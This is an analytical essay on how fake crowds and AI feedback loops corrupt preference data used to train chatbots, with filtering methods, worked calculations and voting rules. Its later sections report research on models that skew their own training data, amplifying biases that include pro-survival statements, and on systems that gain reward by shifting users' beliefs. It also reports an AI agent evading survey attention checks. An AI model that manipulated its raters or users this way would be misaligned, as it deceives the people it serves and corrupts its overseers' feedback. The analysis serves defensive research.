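Deliberation takes too long for most questions on which a company collects preference data. A quicker option is to remove the existing answers the company doesn't trust, or give them less weight. This is easy to defend when no person gave the answer, but harder when it came from someone like the rater, who meant what she said.

### Synthetic respondents

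A company can look for synthetic respondents by checking whether AI wrote the text, whether many answers follow a common pattern, and whether a real person is behind each account.

AI-text detectors are little use for most preference data, because a rater who clicks the better of two answers doesn't write anything. When raters do explain their choices, a detector may flag real people who had help from AI. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the crowd workers in their study had used a language model to summarise a text. Attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, used to catch simple bots. But in 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that took surveys and passed 99.8 per cent of these checks.

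When synthetic respondents are rare, even a good detector can remove more real people than synthetic respondents. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of synthetic respondents and wrongly flags 2 per cent of real people. If 100 of 1,000 respondents are synthetic, the detector removes 95 of them and 18 real people. If only 10 are synthetic, it removes nine or ten of them and about 20 real people.

Coordination can be easier to spot, as the flagged responses to the British vaping consultation suggest. A company can compare when answers arrive, which devices they come from and how often two accounts agree. But AI agents can avoid leaving patterns like these, and real people coordinate too, as when a trade union tells its members how to answer.

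Proof of personhood is a credential showing that its holder is a real person who hasn't already registered. The company World, for instance, issues one after scanning someone's irises. Requiring the credential would stop an operator from registering a hundred invented raters, but not from paying a hundred real people to paste in a chatbot's choices.

The rater who read the basic income threads would pass all of these checks, because she is a real person with one account who chooses her own answers. The operator faked her neighbours, whom the company never sees. Requiring proof of personhood from commenters on the news site might have prevented much of her exposure, but the company doesn't run that site. The company could delete every synthetic respondent from its dataset and still be left with the preferences the operator wanted.

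### Grounds for ignoring a sincere answer

To exclude the rater's answer, the company needs a reason to ignore something a real person wants. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), Goodin gives several reasons for governments to ignore certain preferences. He calls this "laundering preferences", and he mainly has cruel preferences in mind, such as those of racists and sadists.

Goodin distinguishes filtering what goes into a decision from filtering what comes out. A bill of rights is an output filter, because it lets every preference count and then forbids certain results. He favours input filters for hateful preferences because, he argues, a government insults people merely by officially taking such preferences into account.

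An AI company could drop exposed raters' choices about basic income, or it could keep them and make the chatbot present both sides whatever raters prefer. The second option doesn't require the company to know who was exposed, but it also overrides people who had good reasons for wanting a one-sided answer.

Goodin tries to justify most laundering by people's own preferences rather than someone else's idea of their true interests. This justification partly works for the rater, since she presumably doesn't want strangers to fool her. He also thinks officials may override a mistaken preference if people will eventually be grateful, because voters can remove officials who get this wrong. But raters can't vote out a company's managers, and a rater who was thoroughly persuaded by the threads may never be grateful.

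People also launder their own preferences. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers often voted differently on public works than they had said they would, because the village's discussions made the community's interests more important to them. A company could encourage this by asking raters which answer its chatbot should give everyone, rather than which one they like. But a rater who wants to do right by her community has even more reason to care what two hundred of its members seem to want.

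Economists have a more general approach that considers the conditions under which people choose. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) start with a cautious rule that, roughly, ranks one option above a second only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. If the rater picks answer A after reading the threads and answer B when she hasn't, this rule doesn't rank the two.

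Dropping choices made in suspect conditions can settle how a person's options rank. For Bernheim and Rangel, a choice is suspect if the person misunderstood her options, perhaps because she overlooked something or wrongly predicted the consequences. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which does not show that they prefer being hit by a car.

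Filtering out or discounting a response requires evidence that the choice is suspect, such as a simple test of what the rater knew. If she is comparing two chatbot answers about a basic income, the company could ask her what the policy would do to her rent and how many local people support it. If she is wrong about the rent, she has misunderstood the policy, which is a fairly strong reason to distrust her choice. Being wrong about local support is a weaker reason, because she may still understand both chatbot answers.

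When people disagree about whether a choice is suspect, Bernheim and Rangel suggest checking how much the conclusion depends on that choice. They are doubtful about following what a person usually chooses, and an operator could exploit that rule by posting every day until the influenced choice became the usual one. Asking the rater which of her choices should count doesn't help much either, since the crowd may have influenced her answer too. If nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, they propose using the choices of similar people instead, which for the rater would mean people the threads never reached.

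### Raters the crowd doesn't sway

The company may not know whose choices a crowd has changed. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) show that it can still learn what the people who resist the crowd prefer, even if it sees each person choose only once. They developed the method for cases such as pension schemes, which more employees join when joining is the default.

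Suppose a company randomly divides its raters into two groups. It shows one group a crowd that backs answer A, and 69 per cent choose A. It shows the other a crowd that backs answer B, and 30 per cent choose A. If crowds only pull people towards the answer they back, anyone who chooses A against the crowd would also have chosen it with the crowd's support. The two groups are alike apart from chance, so the company can work out how many raters of each kind there are:

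| Kind of rater | Choice when the crowd backs A | Choice when the crowd backs B | Share of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | A | A | 30% |
| Always chooses B | B | B | 31% |
| Follows the crowd | A | B | 39% |

Among the 61 per cent who choose consistently, about 49 per cent prefer A (30/61). The data don't show what the followers prefer, so support for A among all raters is between 30 per cent (if no followers prefer A) and 69 per cent (if they all do).

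The company could get a single figure by assuming that followers have the same preferences as everyone else, but this is often wrong because people who hardly mind which answer they get have less reason to resist a crowd. In the basic income example, 40 per cent of raters chose A when they saw no crowd. If those choices reflect what they prefer, only about 10 of the 39 followers in every hundred raters prefer A, and the estimate of 49 per cent is too high.

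Goldin and Reck suggest adjusting for differences between people. In the following example, half the raters are under 40, and the totals are the same as before:

| Age | Choose A when the crowd backs A | Choose A when the crowd backs B | Follow the crowd | Consistent choosers who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 90% | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| 40 and over | 48% | 30% | 18% | 37% |
| All | 69% | 30% | 39% | 49% |

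If the followers in each age group have the same preferences as the others of their age, estimated overall support for A rises to a majority of about 56 per cent. The earlier figure was lower because it left out raters who followed the crowd, and younger raters, who liked A more, were more likely to do so. Goldin and Reck found a similar pattern in their pension data, where the employees most sensitive to the default were also more likely to want to join.

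Another way to learn about followers is to make some of them less likely to follow the crowd, for instance by giving them more time to choose. Suppose this raised the share who always choose A from 30 to 36 per cent and the share who always choose B from 31 to 35 per cent. Then six in ten of the people who stopped following the crowd would prefer A. This assumes that the extra time doesn't change what people prefer, and those who still follow the crowd could have different preferences.

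The method works much less well if some people defy the crowd, as some participants did when AI agents sounded scripted. The company would see the same totals if 69 per cent of raters followed the crowd, 30 per cent always did the opposite and 1 per cent always chose B. Unless the company can rule this out, it can conclude only that support for A is between 0 and 99 per cent.

It also needs two crowds and random assignment. Instead of inventing people, a company could show each group real comments from only one side, but that would still mislead both groups about the balance of opinion.

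Conversion is a more basic problem, because Goldin and Reck assume that the crowd people see doesn't change which option they prefer. If an operator had converted some raters to A before the experiment, those raters would choose A whichever crowd the company showed them. The company would treat them as people no crowd can sway.

### Tests of consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether a rater's response reflects a preference in the first place. They sort responses into four types:

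- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no real opinion but has to answer anyway.
- A constructed preference is one that someone puts together on the spot, using whatever considerations come to mind.
- A measurement artefact results from a problem with the task, such as confusing instructions.
- A genuine preference reflects what someone values, although it may still be rather unsettled.

They recommend dropping non-attitudes or giving them less weight, treating constructed preferences with caution, and fixing the tasks that produce artefacts.

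To tell the types apart, a company can repeat a question later, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask about related cases. Some people's answers vary widely. One rater gave the same chatbot greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harmfulness score to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version.

In one dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't describe preference data in general, since the sample contained only inconsistent answers.

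Filtering by consistency reversed 18.6 per cent of majority verdicts in one set of harm ratings. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harmfulness on a 100-point scale, so a company that used this filter would probably get a stricter chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. They found that demographics and ideology explained little of the difference in consistency, so the filter may not exclude a particular demographic group, but it does give permissive views less influence.

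The rater would probably pass these tests if the threads had thoroughly converted her. She would give the same answer if asked again next month, in different words and in a different order, and she would also support related policies. The more completely an operator converts people, the more genuine their preferences look by this standard. Undecided people who never saw the threads would do worse on the tests.

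A filter can help the operator win. Suppose that out of every 100 raters, 30 are converts who always choose A, 20 always choose B, and 50 are undecided and choose A 35 per cent of the time. If each rater votes once, A gets 47.5 per cent and loses. If the company asks each rater five times and drops everyone who changes their answer, it removes nearly all the undecided raters, and A wins with 54 per cent.

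A changed answer can also be a sign of learning. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 such choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. The 404 people who validly completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer to a repeated choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the choice.

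People were less consistent when the choice was difficult or when they considered more facts about the patients, and modestly less consistent when they took longer to answer. A consistency filter could therefore favour someone who applies one simple rule, such as always choosing the patient with more children, over someone who thinks carefully about each case.

Some participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a company should use their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case their earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons. They also mention methods that give recent choices more weight. These make sense if people are learning, but during a campaign by a fake crowd, the most recent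 choices may be the most influenced.

A company can also compare people's choices with a set of choices it trusts. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate how each recorded choice affects a reward model's errors on a trusted set. A choice that increases those errors is suspicious. In one test, they altered about 4 per cent of 15,000 comparisons to favour flattering answers, and their method detected the altered comparisons better than GPT-4o did. When they applied it to the original data, human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged choices to be wrong.

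To use this method against a fake crowd, a company would need trusted choices from people the crowd never reached. Even then, the method would flag anyone who disagreed with those people, including a rater who supports basic income because she has been poor. An operator would also have only a small set of trusted choices to target. Min and colleagues used just 171 trusted comparisons in their test for flattery. By influencing the people who supplied such a set, an operator could affect which of the other 15,000 choices the company distrusted.

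### Subtracting the crowd's influence

Discounting influenced answers avoids throwing them away. The simplest methods come from websites that show people an average rating before they give their own. On the California Report Card, a website where people rated political issues, researchers let users give a rating before and after they saw the average. They used the changes to build a model that predicts what people would have said without seeing the average. The model reduced the bias by about 76 per cent in a dataset of 9,390 ratings.

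A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose people move a fraction c of the way from their own rating x towards the displayed average m, so that they report:

y = x + c(m − x)

The company can then recover their original rating:

x = (y − cm) / (1 − c)

If people move a fraction c = 0.2 of the way toward the average they see, and that average is 9, someone who reports 6.2 would originally have said 5.5. But if that person ignored the average and meant 6.2, the correction introduces an error. The company also has to know what average each person saw and when. It has no answer that the rater gave before she read the threads.

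A single value of c can mislead too, because people may not follow praise and criticism equally. In the experiment with fake votes on a news site, people followed false up-votes but largely cancelled out false down-votes. A model with one c for both would overcorrect for one or undercorrect for the other.

Research on recommender systems offers ways to estimate influence without asking people twice. Yu Zheng and colleagues (2021) built a model that gives each user separate scores for interest and conformity. The model treats choosing an obscure film over a popular one as strong evidence of interest, much as Goldin and Reck rely on people who choose against the crowd. *Quantifying herding effects in crowd wisdom* (2014) uses the history of customer ratings to separate a product's appeal from the influence of earlier reviews. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich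 and Ramani (2017) set out assumptions that make it possible to remove the effects of a recommender's suggestions.

All three depend on information about what people saw or how suggestions reached them. A website has records of how popular its films are and the order in which reviews appeared, but an AI company has no such records for comment threads on someone else's site. An operator can also mislead these models by promoting an obscure option outside the website, so that choosing it looks like independent taste.

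If a company has measured the crowd's push β, it can subtract β from the exposed raters' gap. In the basic income example, this lowers the gap from 0.8 to −0.4 and support for A from 69 to 40 per cent. The company can get the same result by counting each exposed rater's choice of A as e^(−β) of a vote, which is 0.30 when β is 1.2. Among 100 exposed raters, the 69 votes for A then count as about 21, against 31 votes for B.

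The correction adjusts the total but doesn't identify which people the crowd influenced. If the crowd pushed nobody away from A, about 40 of the 69 people who chose A would have done so anyway, and the correction discounts their votes as much as those of the other 29.

An opponent of basic income could exploit this by running a clumsy campaign in its favour. Suppose the campaign persuades nobody, so that 40 per cent of the people who see it still choose A. If the company assumes a push of 1.2 and subtracts it, its estimate of support falls to 17 per cent. To prevent this, the company would have to measure each campaign's effect, not just detect that a campaign took place.

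Removing all social influence would also remove some useful judgment. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Effects of Social Influence in Peer Online Recommendation*, found that social influence had about half as much effect on what people recommended as an item's quality or its position on the page. It also let people put less effort into evaluating items without making their recommendations significantly worse. A company should therefore try to correct only for the fake crowd's influence, which is harder when real people have started repeating what the crowd said.

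### Counting independent voices

A company can also keep the answers as they are and put less confidence in them. If n people's answers have a correlation of ρ with each other, they provide about as much information about average opinion as this number of independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.05, so small that any two people would seem almost unrelated, 1,000 people count as only about 20 independent people. The margin of error on an even split grows from about 3 percentage points to about 22. Recruiting more people from the same group barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20.

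This makes the company more cautious but doesn't show which way the crowd pushed. The company doesn't need to know who read which threads, only which people might share an influence, such as residents of one town. It also needs several groups or several questions to estimate ρ. An operator who spreads a campaign thinly over many towns would be hard to notice.

The formula becomes more controversial if the company uses it to decide how much each group counts. Suppose one town has 1,000 raters with a correlation of 0.05, and another has 100 raters with a correlation of 0.01. The first town would count as about 20 independent raters and the second as about 50, so the second would get two and a half times the influence with a tenth of the raters. An operator could exploit this by getting opponents to repeat the same arguments, which would raise the correlation between their responses and reduce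 their weight.

People can also agree because they share an experience. If a factory closes and 1,000 residents, most of the town, start to support basic income, their answers will be correlated even if nobody has misled them. Those answers may be a poor sample of independent judgments about economics, but they still show what 1,000 people want.

### Rules that don't require a record of exposure

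Some voting rules are meant to resist a crowd's influence without identifying who was exposed to it. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed one, the "surprisingly popular" rule, in 2017. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the rule selects the answer that is more popular than predicted.

The best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect most others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predict, and the rule correctly selects it even if most people say yes. Across several kinds of question, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

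The "surprisingly popular" rule could work well against some fake crowds. If 55 per cent of raters say that basic income would help the economy, but the threads have led them to predict that 70 per cent would say so, the rule picks "no", because 45 per cent gave that answer when only 30 per cent were expected to. The rule works only if the crowd changes people's predictions more than their own answers.

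An operator who knows about the rule can campaign for the side they want to lose. Suppose 60 per cent of raters would answer "yes" to basic income, and raters would predict that 55 per cent would do so, so "yes" wins. The operator wants "no" to win and floods the site with unconvincing comments in favour of basic income. Support rises to 62 per cent, but predicted support rises to 75 per cent, so "no" wins.

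The rule also works only for questions that have a correct answer. If more people like cheerful chatbots than expected, that shows people underestimated how common the taste was, not that it is a better taste.

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami's "influence limiter", published in 2007, gives new raters very little influence on the recommendations a website makes to each user. Raters gain influence when their ratings help to predict what the user later thinks of an item, and lose it when their ratings make the prediction worse. Because an account can't lose more influence than it has, the net harm it can do never exceeds the small amount it started with. If each of 200 fake accounts starts with 0.001 units, together they can do at most 0.2 units of net harm. The limit also applies to honest newcomers, so the system ignores much of what they know.

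The guarantee depends on the user's own later ratings being a good standard, and a fake crowd can corrupt them. If the operator's comments have persuaded the user, the operator's accounts can predict her ratings very accurately and so gain influence.

Other rules require agreement between groups that usually disagree. Community Notes, which adds explanations to misleading posts on the social network X, publishes a note only if people with different viewpoints rate it helpful. Its basic model predicts the rating that user u gives note n:

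rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generously the user tends to rate, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the user and the note, which the model estimates from patterns in past ratings. The last term is large when a user likes a note because it suits their side. The note's remaining support is i_n, and X publishes the note if this is high enough. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project also looked for agreement across opinion groups when about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot.

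Requiring a majority in each group makes it less useful to raise support in only one. Suppose 60 per cent of left-leaning raters and 30 per cent of right-leaning ones choose option A, and the two groups are the same size. An operator who raises support on the left to 95 per cent would bring A's average from 45 to 62.5 per cent, enough to win an ordinary vote. A would still lose under the group rule because its support on the right is only 30 per cent.

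The operator would have to persuade people on the right as well, perhaps with invented conservatives who gradually change their minds. The supposed sceptic in the basic income threads already does this. If the threads persuade both sides equally, agreement between the two sides looks like the most trustworthy kind.

It is also easier to block a proposal than to get one through. If 60 per cent of each group supports a proposal, an operator can block it by lowering support in one group to 49 per cent, even though average support across the two groups would still be 54.5 per cent. The company chooses the default outcome when the groups disagree, which gives an advantage to anyone who prefers that outcome.

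### Who loses influence

Operators choose their targets deliberately. In 2019, the US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that Russia's Internet Research Agency had targeted African Americans more than any other group. If a company had discounted answers according to exposure, it could have given Black Americans' views less weight because a foreign government had tried to deceive them. This would have further weakened the voice of a group the operator had already harmed.

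Leaving the responses uncorrected also takes influence away from people. If the threads raise one town's support for A from 40 to 69 per cent, raters elsewhere who prefer B may lose a vote they would have won. The company has to weigh that loss against the influence the town's raters would lose if it corrected for the crowd.

A company can reduce the harm to the town by correcting the answers without reducing the town's share of the vote. Suppose the town supplies 100 of the company's 1,000 raters, all of whom have read the threads. If the company counts each of their choices of A as 0.30 of a vote, the town is left with about 52 votes, and its share of the total falls from 10 to about 5.4 per cent. If the company then scaled those votes back up to 100, the town would keep its 10 per cent, with 40 per cent of its votes going to A.

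But the town would still be represented by the company's estimate of what its people would have said without the influence. That is little consolation to residents who now sincerely want A, and critics of preference purification would ask why the estimate should count as their view more than what they now say. Filtering is more drastic, since the people it removes have no say at all. The case for either method is strongest when people would give up their preference if they learned the truth, and much weaker when they have since found good reasons of their own for it.

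Someone also has to decide which crowds are fake and how much influence is too much. A company might suspect manipulation more readily when raters want something expensive than when they want what it already sells. A government could dismiss its opponents as victims of foreign bots. Even an honest official would find it easier to see manipulation behind opinions they disagree with.

A company could limit this by setting its rules before it sees the results and applying them to campaigns on both sides. An outside body could check the evidence that a crowd was fake, and the affected raters could have a chance to challenge the decision. The company could also publish its results with and without the correction, much as Bernheim and Rangel suggest for disputed choices.

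If A wins with and without the correction, the dispute hardly matters. If the correction changes the winner, the company could keep the balanced answer until it has better data. That is a reasonable precaution against an operator who wants a one-sided chatbot. But an operator who is happy with the balanced answer could then keep it in place just by creating doubt, using a fake crowd obvious enough for the company to find.

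## When the learning system can influence the people it learns from

The operator in the basic income example influenced a company's raters through fake comments on a news site. The chatbot that the company trains on those raters' answers also talks to people, some of whom will supply the next round of preference data. The chatbot could therefore continue to spread the operator's influence long after the fake commenters stop posting.

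### The feedback loop

The influence can go round in four steps:

1. A company trains a chatbot on people's recorded choices.
2. The chatbot answers questions from a large number of users, and its answers change what some of them believe or want.
3. Some of those users later rate answers for the company, and others influence friends and neighbours who do.
4. The company trains its next chatbot on the new ratings.

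If two neighbours both got their view of basic income from the same chatbot, each may mistake the other's agreement for independent confirmation.

In the earlier calculation, a fake crowd raised the share of raters choosing the favourable answer, A, from 40 to 55 per cent, and the share of the chatbot's answers that favoured basic income from 12 to 71 per cent. Suppose the operator then deletes every account, and the next raters use the chatbot but never saw the threads. In the table, each percentage-point shift in the chatbot's answers moves the next raters' choices by 0.1 points (weak influence) or 0.3 points (strong influence).

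| Chatbot | Raters choosing A (weak) | Chatbot answers favouring A (weak) | Raters choosing A (strong) | Chatbot answers favouring A (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, after the fake crowd | 55% | 71% | 55% | 71% |
| Second | 46% | 31% | 58% | 83% |
| Third | 42% | 17% | 62% | 91% |
| Fourth | 41% | 13% | 64% | 95% |

In this example, weak influence fades almost completely by the fourth chatbot, while strong influence grows larger than the shift the operator originally caused. The dividing line is about a quarter of a point. Nobody has measured how strong the influence is on a company's real raters, but it is probably above zero, since a one-sided writing assistant changed people's own survey answers in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues.

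### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of loop can leave a whole population stuck with a false belief. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean a state in which some ideas dominate and persist while alternatives have dwindled or vanished.

Their mathematical model has one AI system and a group of people who all want to estimate the same number, such as the effect of a basic income on employment. In each round, every person makes a new, imperfect measurement. The AI combines people's reports, giving each a weight of λ₁. It then announces the result, and each person combines this with their own measurements, giving the AI's report a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other party's evidence as much as one's own.

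People in the model make one mistake, which is to treat the AI's report as independent evidence when it partly consists of what they told it earlier. If N is the number of participants including the AI, the group locks in to a false belief when:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.11. One person reports a piece of evidence, and the AI counts it at 0.11 of its strength. Each of the 100 people then counts the AI's version at 0.11 of its strength, so together they add 1.21 times the original evidence. They report this back as if it were new, and after ten rounds it has grown to 6.7 times its original strength. New measurements keep arriving, but errors in the earliest ones dominate because they have been amplified so much. If both weights are 0.09, each round leaves 0.81 of the evidence, and after ten rounds about an eighth remains.

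In Qiu and colleagues' simulations of the model, the group converged on the truth when the product was 0.9. When it was 1.1, the group converged on a wrong answer with high confidence in every run.

Lock-in at weights as low as 0.11 depends on the AI adding people's reports together, so that its confidence grows with the number of people. If it averaged them instead, each of the 100 people would get a weight of 0.01, and the product would equal λ₂. The group would then lock in only if people trusted the AI's report more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. They leave out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than people, both of which would work against lock-in.

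They then simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played 100 people with different views on each of four topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The same model played an authority that summarised all their statements. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and updated their views. On all four topics, the group lost most of its diversity of views and ended near one extreme. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, the average view moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

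This shows that the loop can produce convergence, but the set-up made convergence likely. The instructions specified how far the simulated people should trust the authority, and the simulated people received no new evidence about the topic. They also all ran on the same model, so they may have shared a tendency to drift towards the same conclusion.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and fall faster once the site switches to a version trained on newer human data.

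Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. The evidence on new versions was more consistent. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version switches with data. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after new versions arrived, but only two results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might handle some requests better, so that people bring it a narrower range of questions. People's questions to a chatbot are also only a rough guide to what they believe, and even less reliable as a guide to what they want. A company that runs a chatbot could do a much better test by randomly giving some users the new version later and surveying both groups about their opinions.

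### Alignment tampering

A model can also skew its own preference data without changing anyone's mind, because raters usually choose between answers the model wrote. If its better answers share some irrelevant feature, raters who choose those answers for their quality will keep selecting that feature too.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model to demonstrate this. They trained it so that, when a prompt contained "can you", about half of its answers were good and mentioned "AI", and the rest were worse and did not. They then collected four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 stood in for human raters and ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

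Hahm and colleagues paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. In 41 per cent of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12 per cent only the rejected one did. A survey of human raters gave similar figures, 36 and 1.3 per cent. When GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, it chose the one without the word "AI" 79 per cent of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer with the word higher 77 per cent of the time.

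Further training on these rankings raised the share of the model's answers that mentioned AI from 19 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The answers also got better, so a company that checked only their quality would have seen only an improvement. The same method amplified nine other biases, including sexism, populism, advertising for Coca-Cola and statements in favour of the model's own survival.

A separate, unbiased reward model did not prevent the problem, because the best answers available to it still contained the word. The bias stopped growing only when Hahm and colleagues made the answers with and without the word equally good. The bias could also spread to other models. When the researchers trained reward models on ordinary preference data, 5 per cent of pairs favouring the word was enough to amplify the bias about as much as the original dataset had.

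Collecting new ratings and retraining the reward model eventually suppressed the bias, because by then both answers in most new pairs mentioned AI and choosing between them no longer rewarded the word. But answer quality also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features held the bias to 59 and 67 per cent, with the same drawback. Answers from models trained with them beat the original model's only 64 and 70 per cent of the time. With a third design, the figure was over 90 per cent, but the bias reached 100 per cent.

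The mechanism does not require intent, although the word "tampering" suggests it. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and bias, and they leave open whether ordinary training ever produces a link strong enough to matter.

The irrelevant feature could also be a claim about what other people think. Suppose a chatbot's clearest answers about basic income also happen to say that nearly everyone now supports it. Raters choose those answers because they are clear, the reward model learns to favour the claim, and the next chatbot repeats it to all its users, though it may be false. Hahm and colleagues did not test this kind of bias. A company could look for it by having raters compare answers that differ only in whether they make the claim. Asking raters which websites they read wouldn't help, because no outside crowd has influenced them.

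### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The standard mathematics of alignment uses a reward function, which scores everything the AI system might do, and assumes that a person's reward function never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption. In it, Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a person by a cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process. The name comes from the Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that acts in a series of steps.

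In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original state. Bob's ratings of the two actions depend on which state he is in:

| Bob's state | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced | +100 | −100 |

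Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. It loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory, but Bob, now influenced, gives it 100 points for each one that follows.

| Number of steps | Total from always showing them | Total from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob is therefore the better strategy for the system once its horizon, the number of steps it takes into account, reaches three. If the influenced Bob were less enthusiastic and rated each theory at only +20, influencing him would still be the better strategy at horizons of 13 steps or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two cognitive states and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average rating is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system with a long enough horizon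 will always do best by causing the change.

A shorter horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. A system optimized only for the next click is rewarded for offering clickbait, because its objective doesn't count the later loss of users' trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

Repeated retraining can also lengthen a system's planning horizon without anyone intending it. Suppose a video site always recommends the video it expects to lead to the longest visit. It chooses one video at a time, but its predictions are based on how long people stayed under the previous version. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same behaviour as planning the whole visit in advance. A chatbot company that retrains its model on how long people remain subscribers could get a similar result.

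### Eight objectives

The system in Bob's example maximised the sum of R_θt(a_t), the rating that Bob, in his state θ_t at step t, gives the system's action a_t. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with seven others, most of which change whose ratings are summed.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What the system does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at each step | Shows him conspiracy theories if the horizon is three steps or more |
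| Final | Bob's at the end, applied to every step | Shows them, even with a single step |
| Initial | Bob's at the start, applied to every step | Does nothing if he starts in his original state, but keeps showing them if he starts influenced |
| Natural shifts | Those Bob would have had at each step without the system | Does nothing |
| Constrained | Bob's at each step, but his states must develop as they would have without the system | Does nothing |
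| Myopic | Bob's at the current step, ignoring all later ones | Does nothing in his original state, but keeps showing them once he is influenced |
| Privileged | Those of one version of Bob, chosen in advance | Depends on which version the designer chose |
| Unambiguously desirable | Those of every possible version, each of which must rate the outcome at least as highly as doing nothing | Does nothing |

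Coherent extrapolated volition is an example of a privileged objective. RLHF is harder to classify. Carroll and colleagues liken it to the final objective because a rater judges an answer after reading it, when the answer may already have changed her mind. If a whole reply counts as one step, RLHF looks more like the myopic objective.

The comparison with the final objective matters for social proof. Suppose the rater would give the balanced answer 6 out of 10 and the favourable one 4. If the favourable answer opens by saying that most of her town now supports basic income, she may give it 7 after reading it. The system earns a better score by changing her standard, and the company records only that she preferred that answer.

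A system that maximizes the real-time objective can influence a person in ways that no version of that person wants. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. After being influenced, the same person gives 25 and 20. Both versions of the person would rather be left alone, but the system collects more points by influencing them because the influenced version rates everything higher. A fake crowd that made people more enthusiastic about chatbots in general could have the same effect.

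Requiring every possible version of a person to benefit avoids this. Suppose a rater who has never seen a fake crowd scores the balanced answer 8 and the favourable one 4, while a rater who has seen one scores them 5 and 9, and both score silence 0. Both raters prefer either answer to silence but disagree about which is better, so the rule allows either answer and doesn't settle the dispute. The rule also gives an operator a veto, because if a hostile crowd could turn the rater into someone who would score both answers below zero, the chatbot could only stay silent.

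More basically, ratings alone can't show whether an influence is good. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, whose AI trainer is deciding whether to nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but after exercising she is glad of it. Her ratings are identical to Bob's. Most people would object to turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and many would accept the nudge, but any rule that uses only the ratings must treat the two cases alike. Similarly, two hundred real neighbours and two hundred invented ones could change a rater's scores by the same amount. To treat them differently, a system needs information about how the rater's preference formed.

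### Influence that happened before training

If Bob starts in his original state, using his initial ratings removes the system's reason to influence him, since changing his mind earns it nothing. But if someone has already turned him into a conspiracy theorist, his initial ratings favour more conspiracy theories, and the system keeps supplying them. If he then happens to return to his original state and asks it to stop, the best action by those initial ratings is to convert him again.

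The rater's "initial" preferences are the ones she had when the company collected its data. If she had already spent six weeks reading the fake threads, those preferences were already influenced. If she later finds out about the operator and changes her mind, a chatbot that maximises her initial ratings would have an incentive to change it back. Collecting new ratings may not help, because she will keep giving the same answers until she finds out, and the chatbot's own replies will encourage her to.

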